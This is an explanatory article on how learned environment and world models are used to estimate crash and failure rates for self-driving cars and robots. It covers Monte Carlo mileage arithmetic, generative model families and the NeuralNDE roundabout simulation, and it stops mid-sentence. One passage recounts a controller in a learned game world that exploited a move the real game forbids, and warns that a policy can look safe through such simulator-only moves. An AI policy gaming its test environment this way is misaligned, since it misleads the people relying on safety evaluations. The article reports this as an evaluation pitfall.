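# Learned models of the environment for safety testing of robots and self-driving vehicles

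## Why safety testing needs a model of the environment

Embodied AI senses and acts in the physical world through a body, such as a car, a robot arm or a humanoid. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from purely digital AI because its failures can directly cause physical harm. Before releasing a system, developers therefore want to know how often it will fail across all the situations it will meet. Nobody can list all of those situations, so researchers train models of the environment on recordings of real traffic and real robots. The models generate new situations, and researchers test the car or robot on them in simulation.

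Suppose a self-driving car is approaching a busy roundabout. One vehicle is already circulating, another is edging in from the next entrance, and rain is running down the car's camera housing. The car's policy turns observations into actions, such as braking or pulling out. The policy, the sensors and the vehicle together form the system under test, whose safety the developers want to assess. Everything else is the environment. On another day the roundabout might be empty, or the second driver might be looking at a phone. The environment distribution, p, gives the probability of each situation the system can meet, including the starting scene, other people's behaviour and the sensor conditions. Other drivers react to what the car does, so p has to cover their reactions to any move the car might make.

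Some of these situations end in a collision. Together they make up the failure set, F. The failure probability, μ, is the chance that a situation X drawn from p lies in F:

μ = E_p[1_F(X)]

Here 1_F(X) equals 1 when X lies in F and 0 when it does not, and E_p is the average over p, so μ is the share of situations that end in failure. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) defines a car's crash rate this way, and *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) uses an equivalent expression for embodied AI in general. F depends on the system being tested, since a cautious car may get through a situation in which a bolder one crashes. It also depends on what the tester counts as a failure, which could be a scrape or a death.

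Proving that F is empty would be better than estimating a probability, but no such proof is possible for a car in traffic. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) gives the example of a car surrounded by other cars, any of which can drive into it whatever it does. He et al. add that methods for proving safety in every scenario need enormous computation when the system contains a large neural network, and tend to rule out much safe behaviour.

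### How far a car would have to drive

The obvious way to estimate μ is to draw situations from p, by driving, and count the failures. Statisticians call this Monte Carlo sampling. After n independent draws X_1, …, X_n the estimate is

μ̂ = (1/n) × [1_F(X_1) + … + 1_F(X_n)]

Each term is 1 with probability μ and 0 otherwise, so its variance is μ(1 − μ) and the standard error of the average is √(μ(1 − μ)/n). For a rare event the useful quantity is the error relative to μ. Dividing by μ, and dropping the factor 1 − μ because it is almost exactly 1, gives a relative standard error of ε ≈ 1/√(nμ). Solving for n:

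n ≈ 1/(μ ε²)

O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) arrive at the same scaling in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*. In *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, Yan, Zou and colleagues (2023) cite an average of 10^-6 crashes per mile for human drivers. If we treat each mile as an independent draw, estimating this rate with a 10% relative standard error takes 1/(10^-6 × 0.1²) = 10^8 miles. Driving that far would produce about 100 crashes, and a random count of 100 typically varies by about 10. Independence is a simplification, since conditions such as fog tend to persist from one mile to the next.

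The distance depends heavily on the type of failure chosen. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock compared self-driving cars with several failure rates for human drivers, which are listed in the article *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. Putting those rates into the formula gives the distances in the last column.

| Failure counted | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles for a 10% relative standard error |
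|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | about 9.2 billion |
| Reported injuries | 77 | about 130 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | about 53 million |
| All crashes (estimated) | 382 | about 26 million |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that self-driving cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. That would have taken the test fleets of the time tens to hundreds of years. Driving a shorter distance without a failure is weak evidence of safety, because a car that fails on average once in N hours still has about a 37% chance of driving N hours without a failure. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who prove a looser version of this result, want self-driving cars to be a thousand times safer than human drivers, which means one fatal accident per 10^9 hours. At 30 miles an hour, a car would cover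 30 billion miles in that time.

Fleets have since reached 10^8 miles. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Waymo's robotaxis have driven 271 million miles without a driver. Waymo counts 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had, an 82% reduction (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). Those figures imply about 185 such crashes for Waymo, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 7%. An independent study covered by TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo over some 50 million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, so 10^-6 per mile remains the right order of magnitude. But these miles came from cars already in public service, so they can confirm that a release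 was safe but came too late to inform the decision to release.

Mileage totals also combine results from different software versions. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that the count must restart after even a one-line change to the planning code, because the new version may fail where the old one did not. Much of the old evidence probably still applies after a small update, but the mileage alone is not enough to work out how much.

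Some robots need less testing. He and colleagues cite 10^-4 failures per item as a threshold for deploying manipulation robots at scale. At that rate the formula gives a million items, or about four months of nonstop work for one arm handling an item every ten seconds. For aircraft they cite a threshold of 10^-9 per flight hour, and the same precision would take 10^11 hours.

### Why nobody can write the distribution down

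Computers can simulate miles of driving far faster than cars can drive them, without hurting anyone. But a simulator needs a distribution to sample from, and p is not available as a formula or a table.

Safety testing is difficult partly because so many situations are possible. If eight other vehicles share a roundabout with the car for 20 seconds, and each driver chooses every half second whether to brake, hold speed or accelerate, the drivers make 320 choices. Those choices allow more than 10^152 possible sequences, even without steering. Liu and Feng (2022) describe the general pattern in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*: approximating a function of d variables to within an error δ on a grid can take on the order of (1/δ)^d evaluations. Real driving adds more variables, including weather, lighting, road layouts and pedestrians. The number of possible camera observations is larger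 still, because one small image of 224 × 224 pixels contains about 50,000 values in a single colour channel, and a car's cameras record many images every second.

Deep learning handles large numbers of variables fairly well. Liu and Feng think the rarity of dangerous events is a separate and harder obstacle, because most driving data contain almost no information about them. If a model estimates the probability of a dangerous swerve at three in a million when it is really one in a million, its absolute error is 0.000002, which would be excellent in most applications, but it overstates the danger by a factor of three. More recordings help only slowly because crashes are so scarce in them. Yan and colleagues, who built the traffic model NeuralNDE, found that most public driving datasets lack real data on crashes and near misses.

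Engineers simulated traffic long before they had learned models. Programs such as SUMO and VISSIM use hand-written rules for how closely one car follows another, when it changes lane and how large a gap it accepts. Simulators made for self-driving cars, such as CARLA, focus on realistic images and vehicle physics. Yan and colleagues object that the other road users in such simulators either follow oversimplified rules or repeat recorded movements. At the roundabout, a rule that makes every entering driver yield removes the crashes the tester wants to count. The crash rate also comes out too low if the simulation has too few very short distances between circulating and entering cars, even if the typical distance is right.

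Log replay takes the other vehicles' movements from a recording, so their behaviour is not invented. This works until the car under test does something the recorded car did not. If the test car brakes earlier, the replayed vehicle behind follows its recorded path and hits it, although a real driver would have slowed down. Replay can also hide danger, because a recorded driver who gave way will still give way however abruptly the new software pulls out.

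### What a learned model has to supply

A generative model is trained on examples from a distribution p to produce new samples that resemble them. The model's own distribution, p_θ, approximates p, where θ stands for the numbers that training adjusts. A world model is a learned model that predicts what happens next from what has happened so far and the actions taken. Many world models are also generative models, because they sample one of many likely next moments. A rollout is a simulated run in which a policy acts and the model predicts the consequences step by step. Such a test is closed loop, because the policy's actions change what it observes next.

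Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, write the probability of a simulated run as the probability of its starting state multiplied by the probability of each random disturbance that follows. For a car or robot it helps to split what follows by where it comes from. The environment's contribution to a run is then the product of

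- p(starting scene)
- p(other agents' actions | history so far), at every step
- p(physical result and sensor readings | history so far, everyone's actions), at every step

while the policy supplies the system's own actions. At the roundabout, the starting scene consists of the position and speed of each vehicle as the car arrives, along with the weather and the light. The behaviour of other agents includes whether the second driver yields, and what that driver does if the car hesitates. The observations and physical consequences cover whether the tyres grip on the wet road and what the camera records through the rain. For a robot arm clearing a table, the starting scene is the arrangement of the cups and plates, the only other agent may be a person reaching across, and most of the difficulty lies in whether a cup slips and how that looks to the camera.

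Developers can get the parts of an environment model from different sources. O'Kelly and colleagues drew starting positions and speeds at random, learned the other drivers' policies from US government recordings of highway traffic, and used a video-game engine to generate the camera images. They noted that the accident probability is meaningful only to the extent that the distribution of road conditions and human driving can be estimated from data.

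### Finding failures, ranking systems and estimating a rate

How good p_θ has to be depends on what it is used for. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes between finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. Developers also use simulation to choose between two versions of a system, which has its own fidelity requirements. Fidelity here means how closely the model's samples and responses match reality in the respect under test.

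Of the uses of an environment model, finding failures requires the least accuracy. If a rollout ends with the car pulling out in front of a motorcycle, engineers can examine the case, judge whether a real motorcyclist could have ridden that way, and restage it on a test track. The model can be badly wrong about how often the situation occurs, but the situation must be possible and the simulated car must respond as the real one would. Otherwise, engineers spend their time fixing faults that exist only in the simulator. A search that finds no failures doesn't show that the car is safe, because the model may never produce the dangerous cases.

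A model can rank two versions correctly even if its estimates of both failure rates are wrong, as long as they are wrong by about the same amount. Simulation is attractive for this comparison because real-world testing takes so much driving. If one car crashes once per million miles and another crashes 0.8 times, each must drive about 180 million miles for the difference between their rates to be twice its standard error. In a simulator, both versions can face the same starting scenes.

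Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give a counterexample that shows why such rankings can't be trusted automatically. Suppose a simulator reproduces one policy's accident rate almost perfectly, but a second policy makes, with probability 10^-8, an odd manoeuvre that confuses human drivers and causes an accident. If the simulated drivers don't get confused, the simulator misses the accident. Accuracy on one policy therefore doesn't guarantee accuracy on another. The example doesn't show how often real software updates differ in ways a given model cannot represent, which can only be settled by testing several systems both in reality and in the model.

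Estimating a rate is the most demanding use, because the answer depends on absolute frequencies. Suppose one entering driver in 100,000 fails to yield in reality, but only one in 200,000 does in the model. All else being equal, the model's crash rate from that cause is half the real one, even if its traffic looks lifelike, and a measure of average fidelity would hardly detect the difference. Running more rollouts does not correct this, because the estimate converges to the failure probability under p_θ rather than p. He and colleagues bound the real failure rate by the simulated rate plus three errors, which come from finite sampling, differences between the simulated and real systems, and differences between the simulated and real environments. Extra simulated miles and importance sampling, which draws rare cases more often and then reweights them, reduce only the sampling error.

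## How generative models learn and sample a distribution

To learn p_θ, training has to turn thousands of recorded episodes into a procedure that produces new ones in roughly the right proportions.

### From whole episodes to single steps

A full episode is hard to model directly because no two recordings match, which is why splitting it into a starting scene and successive steps helps. If s_t stands for everything in the scene after t steps, including the other agents, and a_t for the action of the system under test, the environment's contribution becomes

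p(s_0) × p(s_1 | s_0, a_0) × p(s_2 | s_0, s_1, a_0, a_1) × …

The chain rule of probability expresses the probability of a whole recording as a product of the probabilities of each step given the steps before it. This product is exact and requires no assumptions about traffic. It lets developers train a single network to predict the next step from the history, so a 20-second recording at half-second intervals supplies 40 training examples instead of one.

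If a model gives each observed step in a 40-step sequence of ordinary driving a probability of 0.9, the whole sequence gets a probability of 0.9^40, or about 1.5%. Developers therefore work with logarithms, which turn the product of the step probabilities into a sum. Small errors also compound, so overstating every step's probability by 1% overstates the sequence's probability by 49%.

### What training optimises

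The standard objective is maximum likelihood. Training adjusts θ so that the model gives the recorded examples the highest possible average log-probability. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) shows why this brings p_θ closer to p, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another:

KL(p ‖ p_θ) = E_p[log p(x)] − E_p[log p_θ(x)]

The first term does not depend on θ, so increasing the second term is equivalent to reducing the divergence. The second term is an average over samples from p, which we have in the recordings, so we can estimate it without a formula for p.

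Learning a distribution is difficult because probabilities must add up to one. A network can easily assign a positive score to any camera image, but turning scores into probabilities requires dividing by the sum of the scores for every possible image, which no computer can calculate. The main families of generative model differ largely in how they avoid calculating that sum.

### The main families

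**Autoregressive models** apply the chain rule until each factor is the probability of one token given the tokens before it. Developers first convert the data into tokens, which are entries from a finite vocabulary. A token might stand for a small change in a car's speed or for a patch of an image. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, then computes a score for every possible next token, and the softmax function converts those scores into probabilities that sum to one. This requires a sum over only a few thousand tokens, which is easy to compute. The training loss is minus the log-probability of the token that actually came next. Sampling means drawing a token, appending it to the sequence and running the network again, which is slow for long sequences.

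**Variational autoencoders** (VAEs) describe each example x by a short list of numbers z, called a latent. A decoder network turns z back into data. To get the probability of x, one would have to add up the contributions of every z that could have produced it, which is again too expensive. An encoder network q(z | x) therefore proposes likely values of z, and training maximises a lower bound on the log-probability:

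E_q[log p_θ(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second keeps the latents close to a standard normal distribution p(z), so that a new z drawn from p(z) decodes into something sensible. Samples are often blurry because, with the usual decoder, the best output for a given z is the average of all the examples that share it. A motorcycle that could be in either of two places may therefore appear faintly in both.

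**Normalizing flows** pass random noise z through an invertible function f to produce x. Because f is invertible, the density of x follows from the density of z and the amount by which f stretches space at that point:

log p_θ(x) = log p(z) + log |det ∂f⁻¹(x)/∂x|

In one dimension, a function that doubles all distances halves the density. Training directly maximises the log-probability of the data, but the network must be invertible, which restricts its design. A continuous normalising flow moves noise gradually along a learned velocity field. At first, developers had to simulate the whole motion during training, according to *Flow Matching Guide and Code* (2024).

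*Flow Matching for Generative Modeling* (Lipman, Chen and colleagues, 2022) introduced **flow matching**, which trains a network to turn noise into new examples. In the simplest form, each training step picks a noise sample z, a recorded example x and a random τ between 0 and 1, then mixes them into y = (1 − τ)z + τx. The network receives y and τ and learns to predict the direction x − z by minimising the squared error. To sample, developers start from fresh noise and take K small steps, each time adding the predicted direction divided by K.

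**Diffusion models** also travel from noise to data. During training, developers add noise to a recorded example, giving y = ax + σz, where a shrinks the original and σ sets the noise level. A network learns to estimate the clean example by minimising the squared error, and the best possible estimate D(y) is the average of all clean examples that could have led to y, weighted by how likely each is. Lu (2026), in *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models*, proves that this estimate also yields the score, the direction in which the log-density of the noised data rises fastest:

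score(y) = (a D(y) − y)/σ²

Sampling starts from pure noise, then repeatedly takes a small step along the score and adds a smaller amount of fresh noise. Lipman and colleagues found that the usual diffusion paths are special cases of flow matching.

**Generative adversarial networks** (GANs) consist of two networks trained against each other. A generator turns noise into samples, and a discriminator estimates whether a sample is real or generated. Training alternates between improving the discriminator's accuracy and changing the generator to reduce that accuracy. Drawing a sample takes one pass through the generator. GAN training is known to be unstable, and *The Principles of Diffusion Models* describes GANs as now used mainly as an auxiliary part of other models.

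### Learning the gap between two cars

An example with a single variable helps show what these methods do outside their data. Suppose a developer has recorded 300 gaps between a car and the one ahead on a busy road, and wants to know how often the gap is under 2 metres. The three smallest recorded gaps are 4, 5 and 7 metres, and the largest is 60 metres.

An autoregressive model needs tokens, so the developer divides the distance into one-metre bins. With a single token and no other inputs, the training loss is lowest when each bin's probability equals its share of the recordings. The bin from 4 to 5 metres gets 1/300 and every bin below it gets zero, so the model produces nothing shorter than 4 metres. It also produces nothing longer than 61. With five-metre bins, the smallest recorded gap falls in the bin from 0 to 5 metres. If the simulator picks a distance uniformly at random within the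 chosen bin, gaps under 2 metres appear with probability 1/300 × 2/5, or 1 in 750.

For a diffusion model with a = 1, the best possible denoiser returns a weighted average of the 300 recorded gaps, with weights proportional to exp(−(y − x_i)²/2σ²). At a noise level of 1 metre, it turns a noisy value of 3 metres into about 4.2 metres, because only the gaps of 4 and 5 metres have appreciable weight. If sampling continues until no noise is left, this denoiser can only reproduce the recorded gaps.

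Real networks produce new values because they learn a smoother function than the perfect denoiser. Stopping the sampling while some noise σ remains roughly approximates that smoothing. The result is a blend of 300 bell curves, one centred on each recording, and adding up their tails gives the share of sampled values below 2 metres.

| Model | Share of gaps under 2 metres |
|---|---|
| Tokens, one-metre bins | 0 |
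| Tokens, five-metre bins | 1 in 750 |
| Diffusion, 0.5 metres of noise remaining | about 1 in 9.5 million |
| Diffusion, 1 metre of noise remaining | about 1 in 12,000 |

All four models learned from the same recordings and would look similar on a plot of typical gaps. We can't tell from the recordings which model is right, because even if 1% of real gaps were under 2 metres, a sample of 300 would contain none about 5% of the time. Both diffusion versions also produce gaps slightly above 60 metres but almost none of 70, although gaps that long may be common at quieter times of day.

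Full-scale models are less arbitrary because they also use context. A network that takes speed, lane and road layout as inputs can apply what it learned about short gaps in one place to similar places. Where no comparable recording exists, choices such as bin width, network design and length of training still determine the model's output.

### Computing the probability of a given sample

Every family can produce samples, but they differ in whether a tester can take a particular situation and compute p_θ for it.

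| Family | Probability of a given sample |
|---|---|
| Autoregressive | Exact: the product of the token probabilities |
| Normalizing flow | Exact: from the formula for stretching |
| Diffusion and flow matching | Approximate and expensive |
| Variational autoencoder | A lower bound |
| Generative adversarial network | Not available |

This matters for importance sampling, where each result drawn from a distribution q that favours danger needs the weight p_θ(x)/q(x).

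For diffusion models, the calculation replaces the random sampler with a deterministic flow that would give the same distribution at each noise level if the score were exact. The tester runs this flow from x back to noise, looks up the density of the noise, and corrects for how much the flow spread or squeezed nearby points. Lu lists the learned score, the finite number of steps and the estimate of the spreading as sources of error. When the score is only approximate, the deterministic and random samplers no longer draw from exactly the same distribution, so the computed probability may not match the sampler that produced x. *Joint Distillation for Fast Likelihood Evaluation and Sampling in Flow-based Models* (2025) adds that the computation required grows at least in proportion to the number of dimensions and far exceeds that needed to draw a sample.

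An exact calculation would still give only the model's own probability, which may differ from the real-world probability. *Towards accurate extreme event likelihoods from diffusion model climate emulators* (2026) draws this distinction for extreme weather. It applies equally to the car gaps, where a tester could calculate the one-metre-bin model's probability exactly and get zero.

Testers can sometimes reweight samples without knowing p_θ(x). A model turns random numbers into a situation, so a tester can draw those numbers from a shifted distribution and weight each result by the ratio of their original density to their shifted density, both of which are known. This works even for a GAN. But when each situation requires thousands of random numbers, a large shift makes the weights so uneven that a few samples dominate the estimate. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DIFFTILT)*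 (Khandait, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) instead steers a diffusion model towards failures by multiplying p_θ by a chosen factor, so p_θ cancels from the weight. Testers still need an explicit probability for some questions, such as how often the model would produce a crash that investigators have reconstructed from a police report.

### From video generator to world model

An ordinary video generator continues a scene plausibly but does not respond to a policy's actions. *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore does not count a model as a world model just because its videos look plausible.

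*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) made predicting in a compressed space widely known. For a car-racing game, they recorded 10,000 episodes of random play and trained a VAE to compress each frame into a latent of 32 numbers. They then trained a recurrent network, which carries a running summary of the past, to predict the next latent from the current one, the action and that summary. The network's output was a mixture of bell curves, so it could represent several possible futures. Feeding each sampled latent back into the network produced a sequence they called a dream.

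They also trained a controller entirely inside a learned version of a shooting game in which the player must dodge fireballs. The controller scored well, but *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts that it had learned to extinguish incoming fireballs, which the real game does not allow. In a safety test, a policy can similarly look safe in a world model because of moves that work only there, especially if developers also trained it in that model.

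The later systems PlaNet and Dreamer kept the compressed predictions and used them for planning and for training policies. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) describes the trade-off between predicting latents and predicting images. Latents take little computation to roll forward but are hard for a person to check, while image prediction uses model capacity on lighting and texture that may not affect the task. If the system under test takes camera images as input, the world model has to decode its predictions into images at every step.

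Current designs usually compress video first. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, a world model for the video game Minecraft. Its first network compresses video frames. During training, this network learns to reconstruct the frames with up to 90% of each image hidden. A second network then predicts the compressed frames. Compression makes long videos practical to compute, but it also limits what the simulation can contain. If the first network discards a distant motorcycle, the second cannot recover it.

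The predictor next trains on large amounts of general video, from which it can learn how objects move and block one another from view. Most of this video has no record of actions. Dreamer 4 places action tokens between frames where the actions were recorded and a generic placeholder where they were not. Hafner and colleagues found that the model needed only a small amount of labelled data to learn the effects of actions. Other systems, such as LAPA, infer the missing actions. LAPA assigns a code to the change between two frames and later uses a small set of robot recordings to translate the codes into commands.

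Many existing video generators denoise all the frames of a clip together, so early frames can depend on later ones. They need to be adapted for testing a policy, because the policy has to receive one frame before it chooses the action that shapes the next. Hou and colleagues describe how Vid2World converts a pretrained video diffusion model so that each frame depends only on the past, and how IRASim, a simulator for robot arms, feeds each action into the part of the network that generates the corresponding frame. DreamDojo is first trained on videos that people filmed from their own viewpoint, then on data from the particular robot.

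A model with an action input may not use it correctly. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *World Models for Embodied Intelligence*, note that a model can accept a command, ignore it and still return a smooth, realistic video. They also warn that recorded actions and their outcomes may share a hidden cause. At the roundabout, human drivers mostly pull out when they can tell that the other car is slowing, perhaps from a cue the cameras miss. A model trained on those recordings may learn that other cars slow down whenever someone pulls out. It would then simulate the other car slowing for a reckless policy when a real driver would have hit the vehicle. Recordings of the same manoeuvre at both good and bad moments could correct this error, but more recordings of careful drivers would not.

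During a rollout, the model takes its own predictions as input instead of recorded frames, so errors can build up. If each new frame adds one unit of error and existing error grows by 5% per frame, the total after 100 frames, or ten seconds at ten frames a second, is about 2,600 units. If existing error instead shrinks by 5% per frame, the total never exceeds 20. Developers therefore try to make the model tolerant of its own mistakes. Dreamer 4 adds a little noise to past frames during a rollout, which its training has prepared it to handle. Its network also predicts the clean frame directly, because Hafner and colleagues found that predicting the direction from noise to data, as in standard flow matching, can leave fine-grained errors that accumulate over long videos.

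## Learning how other road users behave

*Distributionally Consistent Simulation of Naturalistic Driving Environment for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (Yan, Feng and colleagues, 2021) tests the same simple self-driving car in two simulations of a three-lane highway. The other vehicles followed the SUMO simulator's hand-written rules in the first simulation, and in the second they behaved according to frequencies counted from recordings of human drivers. The car made 5 million drives of 400 metres in each simulation, about 1.2 million miles in total. It had no accidents among vehicles following the hand-written rules and 276 among those based on the recordings.

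The SUMO result reveals little about the car, because SUMO's rules keep the simulated drivers from causing accidents. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) points out that researchers developed such rules to reproduce traffic flow, and that the rules simulate conflicts between vehicles poorly. The figure of 276 may not be right either. It is equivalent to 2.2 × 10^-4 accidents per mile, more than 200 times the human average of 10^-6. Either the car drove badly or the simulated traffic was too dangerous. The comparison can't show which, because the researchers had fitted the traffic to recorded speeds and distances but not to accident records.

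Researchers call a traffic simulation a naturalistic driving environment if it is meant to reproduce how often events, including crashes, happen in ordinary human driving. Building one requires a model of normal behaviour and a way to model rare mistakes accurately.

### Counting what drivers do

For normal behaviour, the 2021 model used about 8,200 hours of highway recordings. Yan and colleagues sorted the recorded moments into six situations: driving with nobody ahead, following another car, and four kinds of lane change. Within each situation, they divided speeds and distances into small bins and counted how often drivers in each bin took each of 33 actions (a lane change to the left, a lane change to the right, or one of 31 levels of acceleration). In the simulation, every vehicle picks an action at random ten times a second, with probabilities based on the counts for its current bin.

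Small errors in these counts added up over a long simulation. The researchers compared the simulation with reality using the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. For vehicle speeds, the distance was 0.79, slightly worse than SUMO's 0.63 to 0.76.

They corrected the drift by treating speed as a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the current one. Let π list the share of time that vehicles spend in each speed bin, and let P hold the probabilities of moving from each bin to every other. In the long run, traffic settles into the π that satisfies

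πP = π

The researchers looked for the smallest change to the counted action probabilities that would make this long-run π equal to the recorded one. They made a similar correction for car-following. The Hellinger distance fell to 0.15 for speed, and from 0.24 to 0.20 for the gap to the car ahead.

Such corrections cannot supply behaviour that nobody recorded. When the data had no examples of a combination of speed and distance, the simulated drivers followed hand-written rules. Dangerous combinations are among the least often recorded, so those rules may have controlled the drivers at some of the moments that determined whether a crash happened.

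### How NeuralNDE works

Counting also becomes impractical when many vehicles interact, as they do at a roundabout. NeuralNDE, which Yan and colleagues published in 2023, replaced the table of counts with a transformer. Each vehicle is one token, and the network handles up to 32 at once. It takes the positions and headings of all the vehicles over the past two seconds and predicts where each will go over the next two, in steps of 0.4 seconds. Because the network compares every vehicle with every other, its prediction for a driver waiting to enter can depend on a car already circulating.

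The network doesn't predict a single future. It predicts each heading as one value, but for each position coordinate it outputs a mean m and a standard deviation σ, and the simulator draws from the resulting bell curve. Training minimises, for each recorded coordinate a,

ln σ + (a − m)²/(2σ²)

This is the negative log-likelihood of the bell curve, without its constant term. A small σ makes the first term small but increases the penalty for a wrong prediction, so the network learns to predict a larger σ where drivers are hard to predict.

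Yan and colleagues added adversarial training, as in a GAN, to limit how much errors build up during a rollout. They ran the simulation forward for several steps and trained the behaviour network to produce trajectories that a discriminator couldn't distinguish from recorded ones. This discourages faults such as drifting off the road.

Even so, the behaviour network alone produced far too many crashes, so the researchers added two modules. The first, a safety mapping network, changes the vehicles' movements to prevent an imminent collision. It learned from a physical rule that makes two vehicles repel each other, but only along their directions of travel. If the behaviour network predicts a collision in the next 0.4 seconds, the second module, the conflict critic, allows it with a small probability and otherwise passes the movements to the safety mapping network.

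The researchers set that probability from accident records, in two stages. They began with one acceptance probability u for all crashes, ran the simulation, measured its crash rate c, and updated u:

new u = u × (real crash rate / c)

They repeated this until the rates agreed. Then they gave each crash type j its own acceptance probability:

acceptance for type j = u × (real share of type j / simulated share of type j)

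Suppose u = 0.02 gives the right crash rate, but rear-end collisions make up 50% of simulated crashes and only 25% of real ones. The critic should then accept a predicted rear-end collision with probability 0.01. If angle collisions make up 30% of simulated crashes and 45% of real ones, their acceptance probability should be 0.03.

### Fifteen thousand hours at one roundabout

Yan and colleagues tested NeuralNDE on a busy two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan, which had the fourth-highest crash rate in the state. Roadside sensors had recorded the traffic, and police reports covered the crashes there from 2016 to 2020. In about 15,000 simulated hours, NeuralNDE produced 1.25 × 10^-4 crashes per kilometre, compared with 1.21 × 10^-4 at the real roundabout. Its mix of crash types also matched the police reports closely.

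Both results were largely guaranteed, because the critic's probabilities were chosen to produce them. They show that the calibration converged without distorting normal traffic, but they would look much the same if the simulated drivers crashed for the wrong reasons. The 3% difference between the simulated and real crash rates is also smaller than the uncertainty in the real rate. Police reports miss 30–40% of minor or non-injury crashes, according to *Simulating the Unseen* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025). If a third of all crashes at the roundabout went unreported, the true rate would be 50% higher than the target.

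The results for severity and near misses are more informative because the critic was not adjusted to match them. Yan and colleagues estimated severity from the change in each vehicle's velocity on impact, and found injury levels similar to those in the police reports. For near misses, they compared the distances between vehicles less than 10 metres apart. They also divided the roundabout into squares 1.3 metres wide and measured the time between one vehicle leaving a square and another entering it. NeuralNDE closely reproduced the distributions of these distances and times.

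These tests aren't fully independent of the fitting. Severity depends partly on crash type, which the researchers did fit, and the behaviour network learned its distances and timings from the same roundabout. The near-miss results are good evidence that the model captures how closely drivers pass each other at that site, but they don't show that it would do so elsewhere. The researchers also tried a German roundabout, but only for normal driving. Their small road network of a roundabout joined to an intersection used SUMO traffic instead of real recordings, so it tested whether the method could be extended, not whether the result was realistic.

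Yan and colleagues found that the safety mapping network cut the crash rate by several orders of magnitude. Most of the collisions that the behaviour network predicts are therefore model errors, and the crashes that remain are a calibrated sample of those errors. Some closely resemble real crashes. The researchers show footage of real crashes beside simulated ones in which a driver fails to yield, drifts into the next lane or runs into a stopped car. But within a crash type, the critic accepts every predicted collision with the same probability, however unlikely a real driver would be to make that mistake.

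The corrections also come very late. A car travelling at 20 miles an hour covers about 3.6 metres in 0.4 seconds, and hard braking at 8 m/s² would shorten that distance by only 0.6 metres. If the safety mapping network moves a car by more than that 0.6 metres, it prevents a crash that a real driver could no longer have avoided.

### Simulating the mistakes behind crashes

The Michigan researchers have since tried to model the causes of crashes more directly. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) simulated traffic at Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track. For ordinary driving, they went back to rules for following other cars and changing lanes, and fitted the car-following rules to recordings. To make the simulated drivers inattentive, they gave each one a small probability at every step of ignoring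 something nearby for a while, such as another vehicle or a traffic light.

The updated method appeared in October 2026. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, draw on a classification of human errors in which failures of recognition account for about 41%, poor decisions for 33%, poor execution for 11% and sleep for 7%. To calibrate the probabilities of the different errors, they predict the rate of each crash type k as

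R̂_k = A_k1 I_1 + A_k2 I_2 + …

A_ki is the contribution of error i to crash type k, and I_i is the factor by which the calibration changes that error's probability. The researchers choose the factors, each between 0.5 and 2, that bring the predicted rates closest to the real ones. Then they rerun the simulation and repeat the process.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates traffic at Mcity, a closed track. Because Mcity has no public traffic, the researchers compared the simulated crash rate with five years of Michigan crash records. The simulation produced 2.93 × 10^-6 crashes per mile, and the state's rate was 3.00 × 10^-6. The mix of crash types and locations also resembles Ann Arbor's. The researchers had fitted the simulation to these quantities. They also recorded simulated traffic density,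 speeds and waiting times at lights, but had no real data to compare them with.

The equation assumes that doubling the probability of an error doubles the crashes it causes. This is reasonable when one mistake is enough to cause a crash. Suppose a driver entering a roundabout overlooks a circulating car with probability p. The circulating driver is also inattentive with probability p, and always fails to avoid the collision when inattentive, but only 10% of the time when attentive. The chance of a crash is roughly p × (0.1 + p). At p = 0.0001, doubling p almost exactly doubles the crash rate. At p = 0.1, it triples the rate, because many more crashes involve two inattentive drivers. For crashes that happen only when both drivers make a mistake, doubling p always quadruples the rate. The equation can also overestimate the increase, because repeating a mistake adds little danger when the driver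 is already ignoring the road.

Liu and colleagues say that the proportionality holds only locally, so they limit each change and rerun the simulation. The repeated runs should remove most of the error from the final crash rate, but they don't guarantee that the model will respond correctly to a new situation, such as denser traffic or a self-driving car in place of one of the human drivers.

A deeper problem would remain even if proportionality held exactly. A crash requires someone to make a mistake and someone else to fail to avoid the consequences, but the crash rate reveals only the product of the two probabilities. If simulated drivers avoid collisions too well, calibration makes up for it by giving them too many mistakes. Here is a made-up example for the roundabout:

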